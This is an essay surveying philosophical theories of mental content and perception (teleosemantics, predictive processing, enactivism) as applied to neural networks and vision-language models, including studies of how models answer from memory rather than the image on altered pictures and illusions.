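Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) focuses more directly on what explains success. Shea begins with a system's task functions, roughly the outcomes that it achieves in a range of circumstances and that selection or learning has stabilised. A state's content is then the information it carries that explains how the system achieves those outcomes. Suppose that 900 of the 960 horse pictures contain a fence, and that the horse unit responds to fences. The network sorts the pictures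 well because the unit indicates fences, so the unit's content is "fence". When the network calls a cow behind a fence a horse, the unit correctly indicates the fence, and the mistake occurs later in the processing.

Shea also allows that a set of states can represent something by sharing its structure, as a map does. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, an early text-only model, some colour words with the numeric codes for those colours. GPT-3 then did well at supplying the codes for other colour words, which suggests that its states for the words were related to each other in something like the way the colours are. But there is some mapping between almost any two sets of things, so a mapping by itself is weak evidence of representation, even if many different networks arrive at the same structure.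 *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies Shea's approach and concludes that a shared structure gives states content only if the system uses that structure in a way that explains its success at a task. The paper considers it a real possibility that text-only models do this.

### What the state would learn to do

In Buckner's own theory, what an internal state is about depends on where learning is taking it. He describes an animal that mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck. The animal has learned that ducks quack and have feathers, so its duck state leads it to expect both. When the decoy doesn't quack, the animal can learn from the failed prediction that something was wrong, but not what. Perhaps it gives quacking more weight next time. Changes that lead to further failures don't last, and over many encounters the state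 settles on a cluster of features that really do go together, which in practice are the features of ducks.

When a state indicates certain features in an environment, Buckner defines its content as the property that error-correction learning makes the state systematically likely to indicate better in that environment, if the state changes at all. A state can thus be about ducks before the animal can reliably tell a duck from a decoy. When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a big kitty. She had never been any better at distinguishing cats from tigers, so a theory based only on her past might imply that her word covered both. Buckner thinks it meant "cat" all along, because she was going to learn the difference. A frog that would never learn to stop snapping at metal pellets as if they were flies has no content of this kind.

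The theory makes testable predictions. Ravens hide food and guard it more carefully when another raven is watching, but they might be responding only to the direction of the other bird's gaze. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner trained ravens to spy on an experimenter's hiding places through a peephole. Later, when the birds hid food in a room with the peephole open and a loudspeaker playing the sounds of another raven, they guarded the food as if they could be seen, although there was no gaze to follow. A state that comes to respond to a new cue like this is more plausibly about seeing than about gaze.

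The horse unit does badly by this standard. Buckner sets aside networks that learn from labels, because the person who supplies the labels decides what the network's responses should be about, and a theory of content is supposed to explain how that gets settled. The classifier's weights are also fixed once training ends, so it will keep responding to badly lit cows, as the frog keeps snapping at pellets. MAE, the network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, is closer to what Buckner has in mind, since it gets its error signal from the image itself. But its learning also stops when training does. If a company later resumed training with new data, what today's state came to indicate would depend on which data the company chose, and it would be odd if that choice determined what the state is about now.

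### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, assembling an exact replica of a living person. This replica, Swampman, walks and talks like anyone else but has no history of selection. If content depends on such a history, none of his internal states is about anything, and nothing in his head represents a tree even as he steps around it.

Papineau describes two replies to the Swampman objection. Some teleosemanticists accept the conclusion and say that a good theory may overrule a few intuitions, just as biology overruled the intuition that whales are fish. Papineau prefers to say that teleosemantics is a discovery about the representing systems that actually exist, as chemistry discovered what water is made of. All of these systems have histories of selection, because such complicated and useful mechanisms don't arise by chance. If a Swampman did appear,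 teleosemantics would be false.

The equivalent in AI would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights exactly. It would caption every photograph as the trained model does, but according to teleosemantics only the trained model's states would have content. This seems hard to accept if we talk about content to explain what the model gets right. It is less of a problem for Buckner's theory, because Swampman could learn from failed predictions as well as anyone. But Buckner's full definition requires the learning to function properly, and he would have to explain what that means without appealing to a history of selection.

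Actual models have training histories, so the more pressing question is whether those histories are the right kind to make internal states about something. The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* traces a language model's purposes back from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts its weights, to the people who developed the procedure, and from them to evolution, but it does not treat that chain as a necessary part of the theory. Papineau accepts that learning can create functions, as genes can, but he distinguishes these cases from representations that get their meaning from a conscious designer, such as codes. A trained network fits neither description neatly, because engineers choose the goal of training but nobody decides what the horse unit will respond to.

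### What training selects for

Before it becomes a chatbot, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. It reinforces a state that helps the model predict "horse" after "she saddled the" because those words often occur together. If every text said that horses have five legs, training would reinforce states that led to "five".

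*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) concludes from considerations like these that the activations of such a model represent statistics about which words occur together. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, or train it further, often on people's ratings of its answers. According to the paper, this makes its states represent human beliefs, but still not the world. In Papineau's scheme, the behaviour is an answer, the end is a good rating, and the condition that ensures this end is that the rater believes the answer. The paper adds that a system can be competent in matters that concern the world without having states directed at it, at least where understanding is concerned.

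Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues along similar lines that language models derive their connection to the world from the people who rate them. He points out that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that have to feed and flee, whereas training selects language models for saying acceptable things. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) examined whether training on text could give a model functions directed at particular things in the world.

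Coelho Mollo and Millière give the fullest reply in the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026). They set two conditions for a state to be about something outside language. It must carry information about the thing, and selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think a state can meet the first condition indirectly, through text. Most people know of enriched uranium only through what others have said or written, yet their thoughts are about uranium.

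For the second condition, they distinguish a model's immediate function, predicting the next token, from the further functions that prediction serves. Developers often tell raters to reward truthful answers. If a state survives fine-tuning because it helps the model give true answers, its success depends on how the world is, and a false answer is a failure. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) also argues that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, according to the leading theories of representation. Part of the evidence is that probes can recover facts about the world from activations. That supports the information condition, but it is not evidence about what training selected for.

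But raters make mistakes. Suppose that a rater's beliefs are right about 95 questions out of 100. A model that matches the rater's beliefs gets a good rating on all 100, while a model that tells the truth gets one on only 95. Frequent false alarms don't matter in the monkeys' case because the benefit comes only when there is an eagle, but here the benefit comes when the rater is convinced, even if the answer is false. So where ratings are the only feedback, the challenge seems to succeed on Papineau's way of assigning content. Shea's way gives the reply a better chance, because the rater may have formed the 95 true beliefs by looking the answers up. In that case, the facts help to explain why the model's answers succeed.

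The challenge may also prove too much. A child learns the word "horse" largely from adults, who approve when the child uses it as they would, yet few people conclude that the child's word is about adult beliefs. The child can also learn about horses in other ways, such as by seeing and touching them, and a language model has other ways to learn too. For example, whether its code runs doesn't depend on what a rater thinks. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from written records of games. It developed internal states that track the positions of the pieces, apparently because tracking the board helps predict the moves.

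### From words to pictures

The challenge still applies to models that take images, although they can satisfy the information condition more easily. A photograph of a horse depends on the horse and the light, and it would look the same if the photographer thought the animal was a mule. But using images does not by itself help satisfy the selection condition, which depends on what training rewards.

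The classifier learned from human labels, so the argument about beliefs applies directly to it. CLIP, LLaVA-1.5's encoder, learned from captions, which reflect what people chose to write about the images. Coelho Mollo and Millière found no obvious way for that training to give CLIP functions that concern the world, and concluded that a text-only model fine-tuned for truth could be better placed to have such functions than a model trained on images. Networks such as DINOv2 and MAE learn from relations between parts or views of an image instead of captions, but these relations are a visual counterpart of word statistics.

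Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime. A network trained on millions of these recordings would learn to continue them convincingly. Its sensory input would be far richer than any current model's, but its training would still reward it only for predicting the recordings.

What a model's internal states are about can depend on where the correct answers used in training come from. If a model learns to read chest X-rays from radiologists' opinions, training selects for states that indicate what a radiologist would say, whereas training on later biopsy results selects more nearly for states that indicate disease. When a biopsy contradicts the radiologist, the two methods train the model's states differently, even if the X-rays and the network are the same. A vision-language model's training usually mixes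 captions, people's answers and other sources, so there may be no single answer to what kind of thing its states are about.

Robots provide the clearest case for world-directed content. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with the robot's own movements. They argue that some of these models' internal states survive training because they help the robot choose actions that succeed. Whether the robot grasps a cup, for example, depends on where the cup actually is, regardless of what anyone believes about its location. Attaching a language model to a robot isn't enough. In an earlier system called SayCan, a language model broke instructions into steps for a robot, but the model's weights never changed according to whether the robot carried them out.

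The contents of a model's internal states may not match human concepts. Training might favour a state that tracks something useful that nobody has a word for. A researcher looking for "horse" could mistake such a state for a horse detector that makes errors.

### An error or a second meaning

Many methods for interpreting networks look for activations that are strong when a certain thing is present. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on an online forum, the alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen argue that these methods face the disjunction problem. They mention a neuron that responds to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and may also respond to an impersonator. The neuron might stand only for Berry and respond to the impersonator in error, or it might stand for both, and a record of when it is active would be the same in either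 case.

One unit or direction in a network often responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth and Petersen worry that some of these responses are errors rather than extra meanings. They suggest examining what training optimised an activation for as well as what it responds to, though Wentworth says he isn't sure this is the right solution.

Several commenters doubted that history could settle what a state is about. One supposed that none of his ancestors had ever seen a cow at night. Selection would then never have discouraged the horse state from responding to one, so the past would give no reason to call the response a malfunction. He proposed looking at future selection instead, which is close to Buckner's idea. Another commenter questioned whether training puts pressure on individual components. A network could recognise objects perfectly with units that respond to "horse or night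 cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", as long as it had enough of them in the right combinations. Training would then have shaped the whole network to recognise horses without shaping any single unit to do so.

Another commenter thought that a state is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions. Someone who takes an animal outside at night for a horse, and confidently expects a torch to reveal one, is wrong if the torch reveals a cow. If they had instead expected brown hair or black and white patches with equal probability, their state might accurately be described as meaning "horse or cow at night".

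This test needs no training records, and it suits a vision-language model fairly well. Suppose the model's horse activations are strong when it is shown a dim photograph of a cow. Researchers could ask it what the animal has on its head, or what a brighter photograph would show. If the model describes a mane, and strengthening or weakening the activations changes that description, there is a good case that the activations represent a horse and that the model has mistaken the cow for one. If its answers allow for either animal, the activations may have a broader meaning. The classifier returns only a label, so the test can reveal very little about what its horse unit represents.

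The test relies on predictions, which are also states with content, so something has to make the prediction of a mane be about manes. A model might also make a bad prediction because of a fault in the processing after the horse state. Another commenter noted that the researcher's method for extracting features may be to blame, since it might produce a "cat" feature that also responds to raccoons even though the model doesn't confuse the two animals. Jacqueline Harding's criteria for representation in language models accordingly include information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation.

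### Doubts about content itself

Some philosophers think there is no good reason to attribute any content at all to a network's states. Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, trace the habit of doing so to an analogy with ordinary computing. A programmer decides what a symbol in a program stands for, and researchers assume that a network has somehow done the same for its own hidden layers, although no person has decided what those layers stand for.

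Beckmann and colleagues argue that the usefulness of a network's activations does not show that they stand for anything within the network. Engineers may object that they can feed the activations one network produces for a picture into another program and get good results. Beckmann and colleagues reply that this makes the activations representations for the engineer, who has chosen to use them that way. They add that each set of activations belongs to one particular picture rather than to a general property, and that nobody can perfectly reconstruct the picture from it.

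The remark about reconstruction is weak, since a map represents a town even though nobody could rebuild the town from it. The point about use is stronger. Causal interventions can show that later layers of the network use the activations, not just the engineer. But the parts of an engine also depend on one another, and they don't represent anything. Showing that the activations have content therefore takes a theory like Millikan's or Shea's, which Beckmann and colleagues would rather do without. They propose describing networks in terms drawn from lived experience.

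Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, argues that image classifiers build categories out of similarities. A red triangle is like a red square in one respect and like a green triangle in another. To group it with the square, a network must in effect pick out colour as the relevant respect, and if it has only more similarities to do this with, it must pick out the relevant respect for those too. Lopes concludes that such networks can approximate concepts but need something more like symbols to have them. A teleosemanticist could answer that training picks out the respect by rewarding one grouping over another, so the network doesn't have to. That might give a state a determinate content, but it wouldn't show that the network can reason with that content as people reason with a concept.

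In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (March 2026), Wu objected more generally that theories of content explain what a state represents by relying on a system already organised to represent. In Dretske's theory, learning recruits an indicator to control behaviour because of what it indicates. That presupposes a system able to acquire the function of responding to it, and Wu thinks this ability is what needs explaining. Wu finds the same pattern in teleosemantics generally and in predictive processing, the theory that perceiving is predicting one's input and correcting the errors.

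Teleosemanticists can answer part of the objection that interpreting a signal requires an earlier representation. On Papineau's account, the consumer, which is the system that uses the signal, interprets it by acting on it. A monkey can look up in response to a signal without first having a thought about it, and evolution can favour monkeys that do this without itself representing anything. On this account, representation starts with useful responses.

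Wu sets a higher standard. The system must use a state in a way that is sensitive to what the state is about, and its own organisation must enable it to recognise a mismatch as a failure. Otherwise, only an observer would see the failure. Adams and Maher similarly require a perceiver to respond to its own errors. Vervet monkeys might meet Wu's standard, but the horse unit fails it, as the vision encoder did, because the unit's corrections come from outside.

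## Perception as prediction

Predictive processing is the theory that all perceiving works by predicting sensory input and correcting the errors, which lets the perceiver infer what caused the input. A system that predicted its own input could detect some of its mistakes without anyone's help. For example, if it took an animal in the dark for a horse and a torch then showed horns, it could use the failed prediction to revise its guess.

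The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued in the 1860s that when the light reaching the eye fits several scenes, as with Burge's tables, the visual system settles on a likely one by unconscious inference. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard turned this idea into a working model of the visual cortex in 1999, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston later gave it a general mathematical form. Two philosophers, Jakob Hohwy in *The Predictive Mind* (2013) and Andy Clark in *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016), developed it into a theory of the mind. Hohwy stresses that the brain has access only to its sensory input and must infer everything beyond it. Clark gives a larger role to the perceiver's movements, which help test the brain's guesses by changing its input.

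### Predictions down, errors up

According to the theory, the brain has a generative model, a model of how things in the world produce sensory input. Given a dog behind a fence, for example, the model generates the sight of strips of fur between the slats. To perceive, the brain runs the model backwards and infers the dog from the strips of fur.

Casnici, Frenkel and Dauwels (2025), in *Bio-Inspired Artificial Neural Networks based on Predictive Coding*, explain how a network can do this in layers. Higher layers represent abstract causes, such as whole shapes, and lower layers represent simpler ones, such as edges. Each layer sends down a prediction of the activity in the layer below, which sends up only the difference between that prediction and its actual activity. If a reader expects "horse" but sees "house", only the third letter produces an error to send up.

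How much an error should change the guess depends on how reliable the input is. Suppose someone expects a parked car to be 10 metres away, and their eyes report 14. The expectation, or prior, has a variance of 4, so it is typically off by about 2 metres. In clear air the eyes' report has a variance of 1. If both are Gaussian (bell-shaped), the best estimate starts from the prior and moves part of the way towards the report:

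estimate = prior + K × (report − prior)

K = prior variance / (prior variance + report variance)

Here K = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the estimate is 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 13.2 metres. In fog the report might have a variance of 16. Then K = 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2, and the estimate is 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 10.8 metres. The error is 4 metres both times, but it shifts the estimate by only 0.8 metres in fog, compared with 3.2 metres before. The theory's term for the report's reliability is precision, which is 1 divided by the variance.

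A brain doesn't have to do the division. It can start with an estimate x of 10 and keep adjusting it by a fraction of this quantity:

(14 − x)/1 − (x − 10)/4

The first term is the sensory error and the second is how far the estimate has moved from the prior, each divided by its variance. If each step is a fifth of the total, the estimate goes from 10 to 10.8, 11.4 and 11.85, and eventually levels off at 13.2, where the two terms cancel. In the networks that Casnici and colleagues describe, the units in every layer settle in much the same way, each using only signals from its neighbours.

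Real scenes have far more unknowns than one distance. To apply Bayes' rule exactly, a system would have to add up the probability of its input under every combination of causes, and 100 yes-or-no causes already have about 10³⁰ combinations. Friston therefore borrowed a shortcut from statistics. The system minimises a quantity called free energy, which it can calculate, and which is never lower than the surprisal of the input, −ln p(input). For the parked car, leaving out constants, free energy is:

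F = (14 − x)²/(2 × 1) + (x − 10)²/(2 × 4)

The adjustments above change x in the direction that lowers F. In Friston's wider theory, an organism can also lower F by acting to make its input match its predictions, whereas a passive model can only revise its estimates.

### Illusions as reasonable guesses

A perceiver that relies on priors makes mistakes when the world is unusual, and the theory explains some illusions this way. The inside of a hollow mask, seen from a few metres away, looks like an ordinary face bulging outwards. Suppose that in the viewer's experience bulging faces are 1,000 times as common as hollow ones, and that the shading and depth cues favour "hollow" by 20 to 1. The overall odds still favour "bulging" by 1,000/20, or 50 to 1. When the viewer comes closer and uses both eyes, the depth cues become more precise. If the cues now favour "hollow" by 5,000 to 1, the overall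 odds favour "hollow" by 5 to 1 and the illusion disappears.

The theory explains colour constancy similarly, as the result of a prior expectation that the colour of the light varies more than the colours of objects. An artist can exploit this expectation by tinting a picture so that grey pixels look red.

In some illusions, though, perception shifts away from what people expected. When people lift a large box and a small box of equal weight, the small one feels heavier. They expected the large box to be heavier, so averaging that expectation with the evidence should have made the large one feel heavier. Defenders of the theory have proposed more elaborate priors, for example about density, that correctly predict the illusion. The theory also has trouble explaining why the mask still seems to bulge to viewers who know it is hollow. If predictions flow down from the top, that knowledge should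 help them see its true shape. Defenders usually reply that what a person knows about one mask doesn't reach the layers that handle the shapes of faces.

### Where AI systems fit

In AI, "prediction" can refer to how engineers train a network or to what the network does after training. At both stages, an image classifier predicts only a label, not its input.

A text-only language model predicts the next token both in training and in use. But if a user types an unlikely word, the standard design has no separate signal that reports the mismatch and no step that goes back to revise earlier states. The model simply processes the new word, and its later states take account of it. One could call that correction, though nothing in the design subtracts a prediction from an input. (Whether a language model that reads back its own output is acting on its input is another matter.)

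LLaVA-1.5 is further from the theory than a text-only model. It is trained to predict the words of the answer but not the visual tokens, so it learns to predict how people write about pictures.

PredNet, a network for video, predicts the next frame. Each layer subtracts its prediction from its input and passes the difference to the layer above. This continues after training has fixed the network's weights, so PredNet partly meets Adams and Maher's requirement that a perceiver respond to its own errors, which LLaVA's encoder failed to meet.

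| System | Predicts its input in training | Corrects prediction errors while running |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | No | No |
| MAE | Yes, the hidden parts of images | No |
| Text-only language model | Yes, the next token | No built-in error signal |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Only the words | No built-in error signal |
| PredNet | Yes, the next video frame | Yes |

A robot can fit the theory without any of this machinery. Many robots track objects with a Kalman filter, a decades-old method that predicts where an object will be, measures where it is, and corrects the prediction using the formula for K from the car example. Casnici and colleagues note that predictive networks with recurrent connections approximate such a filter. A robot that tracks a cup this way fits predictive processing more literally than a chatbot that can discuss the cup.

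### Testing networks with illusions

If human illusions come from prediction, networks that predict and correct should be more prone to them than networks that don't. One test uses illusory contours, which Block counts among the signs of perception. In the Kanizsa square, four discs, each missing a wedge, make people see the edges of a square on top of them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception*, describe how Lotter and colleagues showed this figure to PredNet and found activity along the illusory edges, with a time course like that of some neurons in the macaque visual cortex. Pang and colleagues later added predictive coding to an ordinary vision network, and it also responded to the square.

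Networks without such feedback mostly fail a related test. Researchers redrew handwritten digits using only thin parallel lines, shifting the lines slightly inside each digit so that their ends mark its outline. People readily see the digit, but the vast majority of 109 networks trained on ordinary digits did little better than guessing.

Zhang and colleagues built a network that does much better on these digits without predicting its input, which weakens the apparent evidence for prediction. Their network has feedback from later stages to earlier ones, a first stage that processes several scales at once, and an extra task of finding edges. Feedback of some kind may be what helps, and prediction is only one use for it.

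Colour illusions gave a more surprising result. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a computer engineer, put a blue filter over his own photograph of sashimi, but the sashimi still looks pink to people. GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, described the colour a person would see rather than the colour of the pixels, according to Scientific American's *What Does an AI Do When It Sees an Optical Illusion?* The picture had never been online, so the model can't have learned the answer from a caption. OpenAI told the magazine that it doesn't adjust an image's colours before the model processes it.

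Papailiopoulos called his trials casual and "not a scientific study". They don't show whether the model discounted the blue light, as human vision does, or recognised the sashimi and gave its usual colour. A plastic brick would have been a better test than fish because it could be any colour. More systematic work from the same period, a 2023 test of four open models, found that their answers matched human illusions in only about 16% of cases on average, although larger models matched more often.

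A simple way to tell whether a model is subject to an illusion or has only read about it is to change the picture so that the illusion goes away. The psychologist Tomer Ullman did this in *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024), using pictures such as two circles that actually differ in size. Many of the models he tested still reported an illusion.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with six classic illusions and a matching set altered to reverse the correct answer. Five leading models of the time scored 23.74% on the altered set and 50.87% over the two equal-sized sets combined, so they must have scored about 78% on the originals. Since these were yes-or-no questions, the models gave the textbook answer to about 78% of the real illusions and 76% of the altered ones, which means that changing the picture made almost no difference to their answers.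 A person who falls for the circles illusion still sees a real difference in size if it is large enough, as the Gaussian formula predicts, because a precise report should outweigh the prior.

After people watch steady movement in one direction, a stationary object seems to them to have shifted the other way. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) describes an experiment in which a team at York University in Canada tested people, macaques and artificial vision networks for this illusion. People reported the shift. In the macaques, the object's position as signaled by neurons in a high-level visual area shifted in the same direction. The networks' representations of position still matched the object's actual position in the image.

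This result is unsurprising. A network that processes each image afresh has no recent history to adapt to, so the experiment mostly confirms a known difference in design. The illusion also doesn't clearly favour predictive processing. On the simple Gaussian account, a viewer who has been watching rightward motion should expect more of it, yet the object seems to shift left. To explain this, the theory needs an account of how adaptation changes the signal itself.

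### When the prior beats the image

Models can also fail with ordinary objects. Vo and colleagues used an image generator to add one leg to each of 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals, and asked the same five models how many legs each animal had. The models were right 2.12% of the time. They made similar mistakes with a fourth stripe on an Adidas logo, an extra row on a chessboard, and missing stars on flags. Over seven kinds of picture, including the illusions, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers would normally have been correct. They had scored 100% on unaltered pictures of familiar subjects.

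The expectation can also come from the picture itself. In one task the pictures were grids of dots or tally marks that followed a regular pattern except in one cell. When asked about that cell, the models were right 22.44% of the time and often gave the number that would have continued the pattern.

The pictures were clear, so a strong prior doesn't justify such answers. It could justify them if the view were poor. Someone who glimpses a five-legged dog through a hedge, for example, should probably conclude that there is a second dog, because five-legged dogs are very rare. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) showed people similar pictures for a few seconds each, and their majority answers were right for 98.9% of normal pictures and 97.5% of altered ones. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered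 ones with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In 77% of their mistakes on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number, which is far too often for ordinary miscounting to explain.

When a picture lacked a part, such as one of four legs, the models wrongly gave the usual number about two-thirds of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when there were extra parts. This may be because an extra part adds something to the picture that can attract attention.

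How often the prior overrides the image depends heavily on the subject. In *PriVE-Bench*, a test described in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly in 15.1% of altered pictures and gave the expected number in 84.5%. With industrial images it was right 85.1% of the time. With altered medical images it was right 31.5% of the time and gave the expected answer 66.3% of the time. It was right on only 60.8% of the unaltered medical images, so expectation can't be its only problem there. For a hospital, this kind of error is worse than a random one because the scans that matter most are often the unusual ones.

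Newer models do much better on the pictures that Vo and colleagues made. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.0% on them in 2025. In comparisons that the Chinese company ByteDance published with its *Seed2.0* family of models, Gemini 3 Pro scored 50.6%, GPT-5.2 scored 28% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 21.4%. In a later ByteDance table, GPT-5.4 scored 42.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.5% and Seed2.0 Lite, as updated in April 2026, scored 80.6%.

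The weakness is evidently not inherent in vision-language models. It is less clear whether the newer ones have learned to rely on images in general or have become familiar with this sort of trick picture, which developers have known about since 2025. Recent models still fail on new pictures. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on pictures of unexpected objects in familiar scenes, such as a toaster where a laboratory would have a microscope, and of objects with unusual features, such as furry mugs and five-legged chairs. It also asked what was inside closed boxes. The models averaged between 17.8% and 31.3%. Those scores are low by design, because the researchers kept only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash had got wrong. They are therefore little guide to how common such failures are, though they show that the failures are still easy to find.

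### Where the prior enters

When a model reports four legs on a five-legged dog, the evidence favours the explanation that it encoded the fifth leg but answered from memory, rather than that it failed to encode the leg. Vo and colleagues trained a probe on the output of vision encoders, and it distinguished the leg counts with 95.26% accuracy. The information was therefore available before the language model ran.

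Recognising the subject seems to trigger the wrong answer. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their pictures, accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14% and the share of expected answers fell by more than half. Alzahrani and colleagues kept the parts to be counted sharp and blurred everything else, which raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Changing "parrot" to "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models were evidently recognising the parrot from the picture.

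They also measured how strongly the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens, weighted the patches containing the parts to be counted. In Qwen3-VL-8B, those patches received 35.2% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Artificially increasing attention to them raised accuracy by only 3.3 points on average across 14 models. Warning the models that some pictures were altered raised it by 4.3 points, and switching on reasoning in four of them raised it by 3.8. In the theory's terms, all three interventions give more precision to the visual evidence, but none comes close to closing the gap with people.

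Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, looked for the components that determine whether a model answers from the image or from memory. They showed five small open models a picture of a blue strawberry and asked either what colour it was or what colour strawberries usually are. They then copied activations from the run with one question into the run with the other to see whether the answer changed. The choice between image and memory emerged in the second half of the network and depended on 2.5% to 4.8% of the attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Switching those heads off changed 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour from red to blue, but changed at most 7.5% of the answers about the strawberry in the picture.

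In that experiment the models usually followed the image rather than the prior, the reverse of what they did with the legs. When asked about strawberries in general, they often answered "blue", and their accuracy fell to between 17.7% and 55.7%. One likely reason for the difference is that a strawberry's colour is much more precise evidence than a fifth leg. The colour fills every patch the strawberry covers, while the leg occupies only a few patches that the model has to single out and count.

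The order of events also differs from predictive processing, in which the expectation comes first and the input corrects it. In these models, the image shaped the answer in earlier layers, and stored knowledge came in later and sometimes replaced that answer. No component predicted the strawberry's colour and passed on the difference between the prediction and the input. Researchers who study these failures call the stored knowledge a "prior", and it can have the same effect as one, but the mechanism seems more like looking something up.

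In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) suspect instead that information is lost in translation between the vision encoder and the language model. Two photographs of small birds on branches can have nearly identical captions but quite different representations in a vision network, so no simple conversion between the two kinds of representation can preserve everything. The researchers trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different encoders. Versions whose encoders organised their representations more like the language model's tended to do better on the altered animals and logos. This is a correlation, and the researchers have not shown that improving the match fixes the failures. But if they are right, the language model may fall back on what it has learned about dogs partly because it can't fully use the encoder's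 evidence in the form it receives.

### Does the theory fit everything?

Critics complain that predictive processing can accommodate any result. Suppose the person looking at the parked car says it is 12 metres away. If the report's variance is 4, then K = 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5 and the estimate is 12. A theorist can get any answer between 10 and 14 by choosing the variance, so one who chooses it after hearing the answer can't be wrong. If the answer falls outside that range, as it did with the two boxes, the theorist can choose a different prior.

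The theory also seems to cover too many systems. We could say that a thermostat set to 20 degrees expects 20 degrees, registers an error at 17 and acts to remove it. The camera's white balance has a prior that scenes average out to grey. Friston's free-energy principle is meant to apply to anything that keeps itself in existence, down to single cells. If all these things minimise prediction error, it is unsurprising that a vision-language model does too, and this would give us no evidence about whether the model perceives.

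Defenders answer that the free-energy principle is mathematics, which no experiment could refute, but that experiments can refute predictive coding because it is a claim about how a particular system works. For example, an experimenter can measure the variance of someone's distance judgements in fog when they have no particular expectation. If the variance is 16, the formula predicts an answer of 10.8 metres for the parked car, and an answer of 13 would count against the theory.

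The claim about mechanism also implies separate signals for predictions and errors. Blocking the sensory errors should leave the system's estimate at its expected value, which for the car is 10 metres. Researchers could test this on PredNet, but an image classifier has no such signals to block.

The theory can even count against a vision-language model. People scored almost perfectly in *CounterCount*, which shows that the pictures were precise evidence about the number of legs. A system that weighted evidence by its precision would therefore hardly ever have given the usual number, but the models gave it for 39.1% of the altered pictures.

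The thermostat doesn't qualify either, because it has a target and an error but no model of what causes its readings. If someone holds a candle under its strip, it responds as it would to a warm room. A system with even a crude generative model of the room could predict that a warm room cools slowly. If the reading dropped sharply after the candle went out, the system could infer that the room had never been warm.

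## Perception as bodily engagement with the world

A photograph doesn't always show how big a thing is. A box one metre wide and five metres away fills the same angle in the picture as a toy box 20 centimetres wide and one metre away, because 1/5 = 0.2/1. Someone in the room can tell which box it is by stepping sideways. A sideways step of length m shifts a thing straight ahead at a distance d by roughly m/d radians in their view. A step of 10 centimetres shifts the large box by 0.1/5 = 0.02 radians, or about 1 degree, and the toy box by 0.1/1 = 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees.

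The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë call such regularities sensorimotor contingencies, the lawful ways sensory input changes as the perceiver moves. Touch has them too. A finger moving at 50 millimetres a second over ridges one millimetre apart crosses 50 ridges a second, and at 100 millimetres a second it crosses 100. The vibration in the skin doubles in frequency, but speed divided by frequency is still one millimetre. Anyone who keeps track of how fast their hand is moving can therefore feel that the surface is the same, a perceptual constancy that depends on their own movement.

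In 2001 O'Regan and Noë argued that perceiving is something an animal does, by exercising its mastery of these contingencies. The American psychologist James Gibson had already tied perception to action in another way. He coined the word "affordance" for what the surroundings offer an animal, for good or ill. An adult can sit on a ledge 45 centimetres high, but a toddler has to climb it, so whether the ledge is a seat depends on the length of a person's legs as well as the ledge's height. Gibson thought that people perceive affordances directly, by moving around, without first working out measurements.

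### Does a perceiver have to act?

If perceiving is a bodily skill, a vision-language model seems to lack it. The argument runs as follows:

1. To perceive is to have mastered how one's own actions change one's sensory input.
2. Only a system that acts, or has acted, can have mastered this.
3. A model trained on stored images has never acted.
4. So the model does not perceive.

Short versions of the argument leave out the second step, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

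The obvious objection to the first step is that someone who loses all movement after an accident can still see the cup on the bedside table. A defender can answer that most paralysed people still move their eyes, and that people can keep their mastery after losing movement, as a pianist with a broken wrist still knows how to play. That answer is reasonable, but it means that a person can perceive something without acting at the time. A person paralysed from birth, eyes included, would be a harder case. The theory implies that this person could never see anything, and it's difficult to think of evidence for this claim that doesn't assume the theory.

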